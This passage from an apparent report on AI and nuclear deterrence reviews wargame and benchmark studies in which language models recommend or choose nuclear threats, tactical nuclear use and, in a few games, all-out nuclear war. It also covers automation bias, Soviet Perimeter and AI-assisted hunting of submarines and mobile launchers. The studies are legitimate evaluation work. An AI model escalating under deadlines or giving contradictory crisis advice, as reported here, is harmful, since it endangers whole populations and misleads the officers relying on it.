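On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He judged that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly begin with only five missiles. Ground radars also showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile plumes.

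Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, think Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once if Petrov had reported an attack. Nobody knows how likely this was. Soviet procedure also called for radar confirmation, and much of the story rests on Petrov's own recollections. But he clearly used knowledge beyond the satellite data, which gave a count of missiles but no way to judge whether five made sense as an attack.

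Schwartz and Horowitz fear that an officer in Petrov's position today might simply trust the machine. Training a program to reproduce Petrov's doubts would also be difficult. Zatsepina points out that governments may still be keeping other close calls secret, so the public record used to train such a program may be incomplete, with no sign of what is missing.

### Language models in simulated crises

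Petrov's computers reported missiles, and he had to interpret the report himself. A large language model could also interpret the evidence and recommend a response. To see how such models behave, Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, with 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side learned it was an accident.

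| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached threats of strategic nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part in 14 games, counting the game against itself as two, so the last column represents one all-out war for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it both times through the simulated accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, a figure that includes alerts and threats as well as nuclear use.

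Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose a nuclear campaign on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of restraint.

Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions, which included signals as well as strikes, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

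The games probably encouraged some of this aggression. They rewarded territorial gains, and in some scenarios a model playing a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that acted on that hint was partly following instructions. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of other details in those scenarios.

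Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues took a simpler approach in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

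The models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Threats were much more common. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, had the lowest and highest rates of choosing either nuclear option, at 8 and 23 per cent. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since an adviser might reasonably take the two countries' different strategies into account.

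GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's escalation responses but used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark figure counts single answers, while Payne's counts whole games. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, roughly the average length of a game, would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the hostile opponent and the reward for winning. A model that looks cautious when it answers one question can therefore behave very differently over a long crisis.

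In the benchmark, models also often contradicted themselves when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

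Fujimoto and Benz describe an earlier wargame experiment, run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which all five language models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The newer studies add more capable models, longer crises and repeated questions, but they still don't compare the models with humans. Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to the same scenarios, so we cannot say whether presidents and generals would choose nuclear threats more or less often than the models did.

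A real leader could also delay, telephone the other side or ask for better evidence, none of which the benchmark offered. The leader would fear for real people, whereas a model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a model in military service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the versions they tested. The simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses. If a deadline or a repeated question changes a model's advice, a developer has good reason to check a deployed system for the same fault.

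### Whether officers would believe the machine

Bad advice matters only if somebody follows it. People may trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which might be wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

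The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public (6.5 against 11.6 per cent). They changed them more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5 per cent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). This information made almost no difference among the public. Members of the public switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from the AI in 9 per cent of the easier trials used to test for automation bias.

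Kahn and colleagues see this as some evidence that military education helps. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to take advice. The public survey also dated from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, by which time AI tools were much more familiar. Neither survey tested decisions about starting a nuclear war.

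A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an old warning system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers believe 2 per cent of them, an average of 0.2 believed false alarms. A better system produces one, but officers who have learned to rely on the system have a 30 per cent chance of believing that alarm. The average rises to 0.3, so the better system has made a mistaken launch more likely.

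### Perimeter and the automated threat

A government that doubts whether its leaders would survive an attack may want retaliation to happen without them. The best-known precedent is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because an officer in a bunker still had to order the launch.

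Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers. One of them, Valery Yarynich, argued that it was meant to make leaders more patient. If they received an uncertain warning, they could switch on the system and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate even if they died. In the earlier formula, this lowers V, the benefit of firing early. Perimeter also required an actual nuclear explosion before retaliation, which made it safer than launch on warning in that respect. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

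Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, but its present form is uncertain. North Korea announced in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, as the Modern War Institute notes. This could mean that a computer would launch the missiles, or that officers already have orders to do so.

Automation might also make aggressive threats easier to believe. Leaders may not want to commit suicide over a limited prize, but a computer won't hold back for that reason unless someone programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in the British survey experiment mentioned earlier, which began in September 2023 with 800 adults. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other NATO members in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its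 troops. Half the participants read that President Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that an AI system would launch automatically.

Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. Of these participants, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public, using milder wording, and with 117 British members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions. They report that all three studies gave some support to their idea, though not consistently.

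The scenario made the automated threat unusually easy to believe because British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, an enemy would have to trust Russia's claim or find out by spying, and might suspect that Putin had kept a way to switch the system off.

The extra credibility would come with a serious risk of accidental launch. If an automated system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a 60-day crisis, even if the enemy met all of the owner's demands.

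### The case for AI in early warning

Human judgement is sometimes wrong. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A different officer in Petrov's position might have made a similar mistake, and a good program could have reminded him that an attack with only five missiles made little sense and that the radars had detected nothing.

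Zatsepina summarises proposals for using AI to make deterrence safer. More reliable threat detection could prevent some technical failures like those of the past. Better analysis could help leaders avoid misreading a rival's actions, and simulations could let them practise making decisions in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might reduce the danger if its advice proved more reliable than human judgement.

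Faster analysis could also give leaders time to think. In the ten-minute attack described earlier, cutting confirmation from three minutes to one would give the president three minutes to decide instead of one. That would help only if the armed forces left the extra two minutes to the president. They might instead check less and launch sooner.

Zatsepina replies that the benefits require transparent algorithms, common protocols and mutual trust, which rival governments seldom have. This is a strong objection to joint projects, such as using AI to verify arms control, but a weaker one to better early warning, since Russia could improve its own satellites without trusting the United States.

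The greater technical danger is that AI might make separate sensors fail together, leading officers to mistake a single error for two independent confirmations of an attack. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently of each other, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. Suppose instead that one program processes both kinds of data, and a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from errors in that program that affect both. The two will then agree on a false attack about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often.

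AI would be safer in a separate role, looking for reasons to doubt an alarm. Such a program might sometimes dismiss a real attack. A state whose submarines could still retaliate could tolerate that risk much more easily than one that relied on firing its silo missiles before they were hit. States that fear a disarming strike therefore have the strongest reasons to hurry and are in a worse position to use AI cautiously than states with secure forces.

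### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle when they met in Peru in November 2024. Their statement was an important point of agreement between rivals, but it was not a treaty and included no means of verification. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

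Other efforts have had less support or weaker wording. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI, which calls on states to train their personnel to resist automation bias. The final version dropped an earlier draft's clause on human control of nuclear weapons. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen could cover the subject.

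Experts disagree about which nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine, including Russia, as having said so in some form. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge, and the Modern War Institute calls Russia's position more ambiguous than those of the United States and China. They differ partly over how clear a statement must be to count as a pledge.

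Even a clear promise that a human will make the final decision leaves most of the process open to AI. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 separate systems, according to the Modern War Institute. AI could be used to select satellite readings for attention, estimate the chance of an attack and rank the president's options. If the president then had one minute to choose from the list, a human would still make the decision, but most of the judgments behind it would have come from software. Herbert Lin has complained that it is often unclear whether phrases such as "human in the loop" cover early warning and recommendations about targets.

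The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further than most by promising to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers at least some of the work before the decision, but a human could still approve an AI assessment without the time or knowledge to question it. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would help with "improved situational awareness" and speed up human decision-making.

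A stricter agreement could bar governments from using AI to confirm an attack, or require them to keep at least one warning channel that shares no software with the others. Compliance would be hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable test for harmful behaviour in an AI system. A rival's engineers could also change the software after the inspectors had left.

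## Whether hidden submarines and mobile launchers can be found

Winter-Levy and Pimpale agree that a state can retaliate if enough of its hidden weapons survive, but disagree about whether AI could help an enemy find them all. *AI and ISR*, a forum essay, argues that AI threatens deterrence because it is very good at picking faint patterns out of satellite images and sound recordings. That skill is useful in different ways at sea and on land, because a submerged submarine gives off very little for sensors to detect, while a mobile launcher is easy to see from above but may have moved before a weapon arrives.

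### Listening for submarines

Radar hardly works underwater because salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave that enters the sea drives small electric currents in the water, which turn the wave's energy into heat. A typical radar signal loses most of its strength within a couple of centimetres. Blue-green light travels farther but still fades within tens of metres. Low-frequency sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres, so navies mostly rely on it to find submarines.

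Passive sonar picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller, as the US Navy's seabed and towed microphones did in the Cold War. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) reproduces Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American sensors could pick up the sound of a Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

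| American sensor | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long line of microphones on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol doesn't need to move fast, so the figures for slow submarines matter most. At the shortest range in the table, covering the strait would take 25 seabed arrays.

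Sonar ranges vary so much because conditions in the sea vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change of direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Busier shipping has recently made the Barents Sea about ten times noisier per decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming seas are shortening sonar ranges in most of the areas it covers.

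Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the pulse has to travel to the submarine and back, while the submarine's crew hears it after a single trip. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the pulse weakens with the square of the distance and the echo with the fourth power. The crew can usually hear the sonar from much farther away than it can detect them, so they have a chance to change course. In the Yellow Sea, one common type of active sonar has a range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres.

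*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies expected to expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for the sounds submarines make, could improve detection. Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual. One reason is false alarms. Stefanick explains that a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a submarine. If a network made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine in one of every 100,000, it would raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps five real submarines. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the program less sensitive, but it will then miss the faintest sounds. The AI programs described in public research still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise.

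### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. Instruments can detect this distortion from about a kilometre away, and some people claim six kilometres for new quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so an instrument would have to be 216 times as sensitive to reach six kilometres rather than one. According to MIT's summary of a talk by Sanchez, quantum sensors do not solve the problems that now limit detection. A submarine's electric field is even harder to detect, because natural noise masks it beyond some tens of metres.

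A moving submarine also stirs the water behind it, and sometimes the disturbance forms a pattern on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike relies partly on detecting these wakes. Stefanick quotes Chinese researchers who simulated them and found that the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. A missile submarine on patrol is both slow and deep. Stefanick knows of no evidence that a satellite could reliably track one, but he thinks radar aircraft might detect attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, when they move fast in shallow water. Wake detection might therefore do more to protect Chinese missile submarines from American attack submarines than to expose American missile submarines.

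Pimpale also claims that satellites with lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, which includes their usual operating depths. The technique, lidar, sends pulses of light into the water and measures what comes back. A note in *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the 200-metre figure to ALMDS, a US Navy programme, and to projections from China's Guanlan project. These are weak support for a claim about satellites, because ALMDS is a helicopter-mounted laser for finding mines near the surface and Guanlan is a mission to study the upper ocean.

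A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Light fades exponentially in water, and a pulse must go down and come back. The fraction that survives a round trip to depth d is

e^(−2Kd),

where K measures how quickly the water absorbs and scatters light. K is about 0.03 per metre in very clear ocean water, 0.05 in ordinary open ocean and 0.1 or more near many coasts. Suppose that if the water absorbed nothing, the satellite would collect 50,000 photons (particles of light) from each pulse. That is roughly what one might expect from a one-joule pulse, a dark hull and a telescope a metre across.

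| Depth of the submarine | Photons per pulse, very clear water | Photons per pulse, ordinary open ocean | Photons per pulse, coastal water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | about 2,500 | about 340 | about 2 |
| 100 m | about 120 | about 2 | about 0.0001 |
| 200 m | about 0.3 | about 0.0001 | practically none |

At 200 metres, the satellite would get back about one photon for every three pulses in the clearest water, and would have to pick it out from sunlight and from light scattered by the water above. In ordinary ocean water, even a laser a thousand times as powerful would get back only one photon for every ten pulses. Stefanick notes that a five-joule pulse is already close to the limit of eye safety. The claim about 200 metres therefore looks wrong for satellites, though a submarine at 50 metres in clear water might be in danger. A crew could also dive deeper to avoid lasers, since the US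 Navy says its Ohio class can dive below 240 metres.

Searching a large sea by satellite would also take a long time. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide submarine three times in one pass. If the beam covered a strip ten metres wide, the satellite would have to spend almost 500 days above a sea of three million square kilometres to scan it once. With a thousand satellites, about six would be above that sea at any moment, and one scan would take about 84 days. Clouds, which cover between 50 and 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait depending on the season, would also block the beam.

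### Following a submarine with drones

A satellite that spotted a submarine would soon lose it, so Pimpale expects underwater drones to follow the submarine. The drones' main weakness is endurance. Stefanick cites a Chinese estimate that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at half that speed. Its energy would last about 30 hours at the higher speed and 12 days at the lower one. An American missile submarine typically stays at sea for more than two months, so several drones would have to take turns following it.

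When a drone trailing a submarine runs low on energy, another must already be close enough to take over. Stefanick assumes that drones can communicate over ten kilometres, so there must be one for every 100 square kilometres. A patrol area of ten million square kilometres would need 100,000 drones, plus many more in repair or in transit. He considers this impractical.

Pimpale's reply is fair, because cheaper engineering could make the drone fleet practical. At 1 million dollars per drone, the fleet would cost 100 billion dollars. If prices fell tenfold, it would cost 10 billion, about as much as one new American missile submarine. But cheaper drones would be no harder to hear. Stefanick thinks a signal loud enough to carry ten kilometres could warn the submarine. If the drones had to stay within three kilometres of each other to keep their signals quiet, the attacker would need 1.1 million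 of them. Small nuclear reactors would solve the endurance problem but make each drone nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

### Stefanick's search

Crewed attack submarines remain the most serious threat to missile submarines. They do best when they follow one from the moment it leaves port, as American crews did in the Cold War. If they lose it or start too late, they have to search. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, calculates how long a search would take under assumptions that favour the hunters. Ten American attack submarines search three million square kilometres of sea for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each hunter moves at ten kilometres an hour, detects everything within ten kilometres and never raises a false alarm. The Americans know which fifth of the sea each target is in, and nobody interferes with them.

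Each hunter sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so two of them need about 63 days to cover one target's area of 600,000 square kilometres. A moving target may slip into water they have already searched, however. The chance of finding it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/63).

The chance of having found any given one of the five reaches 95 per cent only after about six months. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent (0.95^5) after about six months.

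By the same formula, hunters preparing a disarming strike would have to search about 290 times as fast to have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five submarines within a day. If AI doubled the distance at which they could detect a submarine, they would search only twice as fast. American missile submarines use patrol areas about ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long. China is getting better at hunting submarines, but American ones still evade it well, according to the Hoover Institution.

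Russia and China would also defend their missile submarines, which they keep mostly in bastions, home waters protected by aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. The longer an American submarine searches there, the more chances those sensors have to detect it. If they detect hunters at three times the rate at which hunters detect their targets, they will find the hunter first three times out of four. A missile submarine can also lure a pursuer past friendly sensors. Russia is developing Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, which could imitate a submarine to mislead pursuers.

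Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, because their owners can use new technology close to home sooner and more cheaply than hunters can far away. For China, this depends partly on its submarines continuing to improve. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged China's Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Chinese experts say that later versions are quieter. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) describes China's undersea expansion as arguably the most consequential by any country since the Cold War.

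Stefanick also assumes that the rivals' sensors and software will improve at about the same pace, which Pimpale doubts. If the hunter had a large lead in AI, the defender's sensors would still be close to home, but they might be much worse than the hunter's. The 20-year forecast is therefore much stronger if the competitors are roughly equal than if one country is far ahead.

Some experts expect the sea to become transparent, meaning that submarines could no longer hide in it. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concludes that this is "at least likely" in most circumstances by the 2050s, as quoted on the blog page *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines*. Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in 2045, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. But the submarines that navies are now building will still be in service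 in the 2050s.

Asia Times reports that the British engineer David Stupples gives a much earlier date. He thinks AI could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s by learning to predict submarines' movements. It also reports on Chinese articles claiming that such a system could reduce a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent, and on a reply from Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London. They point out that the system would need many connected layers of sensors and probably a great deal of data on the target's sounds, which missile submarines try not to give away on patrol.

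### Seeing a launcher and hitting it

Satellites can look for mobile launchers with synthetic aperture radar, which sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes received along a stretch of the orbit to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Crews can still park a launcher under a bridge, or move it in short bursts when they expect no satellite overhead.

AI is well suited to this search. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search or bomb. The greater difficulty is the delay between seeing a launcher and hitting it. A satellite in low orbit is overhead for only a few minutes, and the attacker then has to wait for the next one (the revisit time). The decision to fire and the missile's flight add to the delay.

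Suppose a mobile launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead exploding within five kilometres would overturn it. The area where the launcher could be grows with the square of the time between sighting it and the warhead's arrival.

| Time from last sighting to explosion | Distance the launcher could drive | Area it could be in | Warheads needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
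| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | at least 2 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | at least 16 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | at least 64 |

A real launcher mostly has to stay on roads, so the attacker could leave some of this area untargeted. But if the crew drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large, so speed is one of the cheapest defences. In Lieber and Press's analysis, the shortest gap between satellite views of North Korea was 24 minutes. If the launcher left just after a view and the attacker's missile took ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would need about 21 warheads for that one launcher.

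More satellites would shorten the gap. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale. With continuous coverage, software could follow each launcher from its garrison, though it would have to recognise the vehicle again whenever it left a tunnel or passed a similar truck. Software that was right 99 per cent of the time would have only a 55 per cent chance of still following the right vehicle after 60 such recognitions. Continuous tracking would be more dangerous if the attacker could also steer its warheads in flight, because the launcher would gain little by driving away after the attacker had fired. In a crisis, the launcher's owner might destroy some of the satellites to create gaps in coverage, as Lalwani pointed out to 80,000 Hours, although this would be highly provocative.

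### Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired about 88 Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition patrolled the launch areas every night. Its aircrews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to attack only eight times. Iraqi crews could drive off within minutes of firing and also used convincing dummies. The aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. The patrols probably still made the Iraqi crews more cautious, since launches fell from about five a day in the first week to fewer than two a day afterwards.

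Israel did much better against Iran's missile launchers in June 2025. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the 12-day war. Israeli aircraft and drones were soon flying freely over western Iran, where they watched known bases, bombed tunnel entrances and attacked launchers in the open. Israel's military claimed to have destroyed about 200 launchers, roughly half of Iran's total. Iran fired far fewer missiles each day as the war went on, though it may also have been saving some for later. On the last morning, an Iranian missile still killed people in Beersheba.

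There is little reliable evidence about AI's role. The Associated Press reported in June 2025, citing an intelligence officer, that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sort through large amounts of data when choosing people and places to attack. The officer was describing preparations for the war, so the report does not show that AI found individual launchers once the fighting began. Israel also had agents inside Iran, drones overhead and years of surveillance, which may explain most of the difference from 1991.

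Most of Iran's missiles could reach Israel only from the west and centre of the country, where Israel had long watched the bases. Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles, by contrast, can reach the United States from almost anywhere in either country. Drones could not circle safely over Russian or Chinese bases until an attacker had destroyed the air defences, which would give the launchers' crews plenty of warning. Israel could also look again the next morning for a launcher it had missed, whereas a disarming strike has to succeed within minutes or hours. A nuclear attacker would have one advantage, because it could destroy a launcher without knowing exactly where it was. Even so, a disarming strike that destroyed only half of an enemy's launchers in 12 days would be a disastrous failure, although it would count as damage limitation.

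### Ukraine's attack on the bombers

Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web showed that nuclear-capable forces can be vulnerable when they do not hide. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. Ukraine's security service said it used 117 drones against aircraft at four airfields. Accounts of the losses differ widely.

| Source of the figure | Russian aircraft lost or damaged |
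|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 hit |
| US officials, speaking to Reuters | up to 20 hit, about 10 of them destroyed |
| Independent analysts using satellite images and video | about a dozen visibly destroyed or badly damaged |
| Russian government | some damaged, none destroyed |

The satellite images disprove the Russian account but cannot fully confirm or refute the Ukrainian one, because light damage may not show from above. Drones costing perhaps a few thousand dollars each destroyed aircraft including Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and which Russia cannot easily replace because it no longer builds them.

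The security service also said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing contact with their operators. If so, AI helped guide the drones but did not find the bombers, which stood in the open at well-known bases. A similar attack could threaten submarines in port or launchers in their garrisons. Russia's missiles and submarines were not hit, so it could still retaliate.

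### When one discovery exposes the whole fleet

The earlier arithmetic for submarine fleets treated each loss as independent, which made ten boats seem far safer than one. That assumption makes sense if the main danger is bad luck, such as a hunter happening to cross a submarine's path. It fails if the enemy discovers a new way to detect submarines, because boats of the same design make similar sounds and leave similar wakes. A spy who sold the patrol plans, or a noisy pump in every boat of a class, could also expose many boats at once.

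Let b be the chance that the enemy has a method that exposes the whole fleet, s the chance that it can destroy each submarine with that method, and p the chance without it. If n submarines are at sea, the chance of losing them all is

b × s^n + (1 − b) × p^n.

Suppose a country has 10 submarines and an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of losing all 10 is then about one in ten million. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has a method that destroys each boat 99 per cent of the time, the chance of losing them all rises to about 4.5 per cent. Doubling the fleet to 20 boats would reduce that only to 4.1 per cent, so the money would be better spent on a different kind of weapon.

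Stefanick's calculation has a milder version of the same problem. He treats the five searches as independent, but they all rely on the same assumption about how far the hunters can hear. If the true distance were equally likely to be 5 or 20 kilometres, instead of the 10 he assumes, each target's chance of being found within 60 days would stay at about 62 per cent. The chance of finding all five would rise from about 10 to 23 per cent, because a distance of 20 kilometres would make every search easier.

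The owner of the fleet can only guess at b, but an attacker knows whether it has a new method. In the example above, an attacker with one would face about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived (1 − 0.99^10). By the thresholds worked out earlier, that would deter a calm government but not a frightened one. However, the attacker would also have to trust a method it had never used in war.

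### Which states have other forces to fall back on

A state with several kinds of nuclear forces is better protected, because a way to detect submarine wakes would not help an enemy find a mobile launcher in a tunnel. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* points out that reliable submarines partly make up for the vulnerability of silos. If drones made submarines easier to find, governments might become less willing to reduce their land and air forces.

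Submarines and mobile launchers could still become vulnerable at the same time. If an enemy had a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough against submarines and an independent 5 per cent chance of one against launchers, its chance of achieving both would be only 0.25 per cent. AI could make the two breakthroughs more likely to occur together. Pimpale would use the same radar satellites to look for both submarines and launchers, and a country whose AI was good enough to solve one problem might soon solve the other. If a breakthrough against submarines meant a 50 per cent chance of one against launchers, the chance of both would be 2.5 per cent, ten times as high.

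Russia and China are the best protected because they use submarines, bombers, silos and mobile launchers. The United States has no mobile launchers because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving past their homes. If an enemy could track its submarines, it would depend on its bombers and on silo-based missiles that it might have to launch on warning of an attack. France could fall back on its aircraft, but Britain has only submarines, sometimes with just one at sea, so losing that one could leave it unable to retaliate. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to rely mainly on aircraft if an enemy could find their land-based missiles. North Korea is probably the most exposed of the nine nuclear states, since it would have little else if its closely watched launchers were destroyed.

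### Observations that would settle the dispute

The best evidence that missile submarines can be found would be trials in which a navy repeatedly located slow, deep submarines in the open ocean without knowing where to start, and counted its false alarms. One detection near a port would prove little. For mobile launchers, the best peacetime evidence would be an exercise in which satellites kept track of every launcher for several days despite tunnels and dummies. It would be even stronger evidence if an attacker destroyed nearly all of an enemy's launchers in the first hour of a war and the wrecks were later confirmed.

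Governments would probably keep successful trials secret, so outsiders also need to watch what they build. Stefanick expects any system able to track submarines across an ocean to be highly visible, because it would need so many satellites, drones and communication links. Outsiders can also watch the countries that own missile submarines. If Britain began to build land-based missiles, or the United States cut its Columbia-class programme to pay for mobile launchers, that would suggest they had learned that their submarines were no longer safe. The US Navy has instead made the Columbia class its top shipbuilding priority since 2013. This is only modestly reassuring, because the Soviet navy also kept building missile submarines while American crews were following them.

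## Whether retaliation could be blocked

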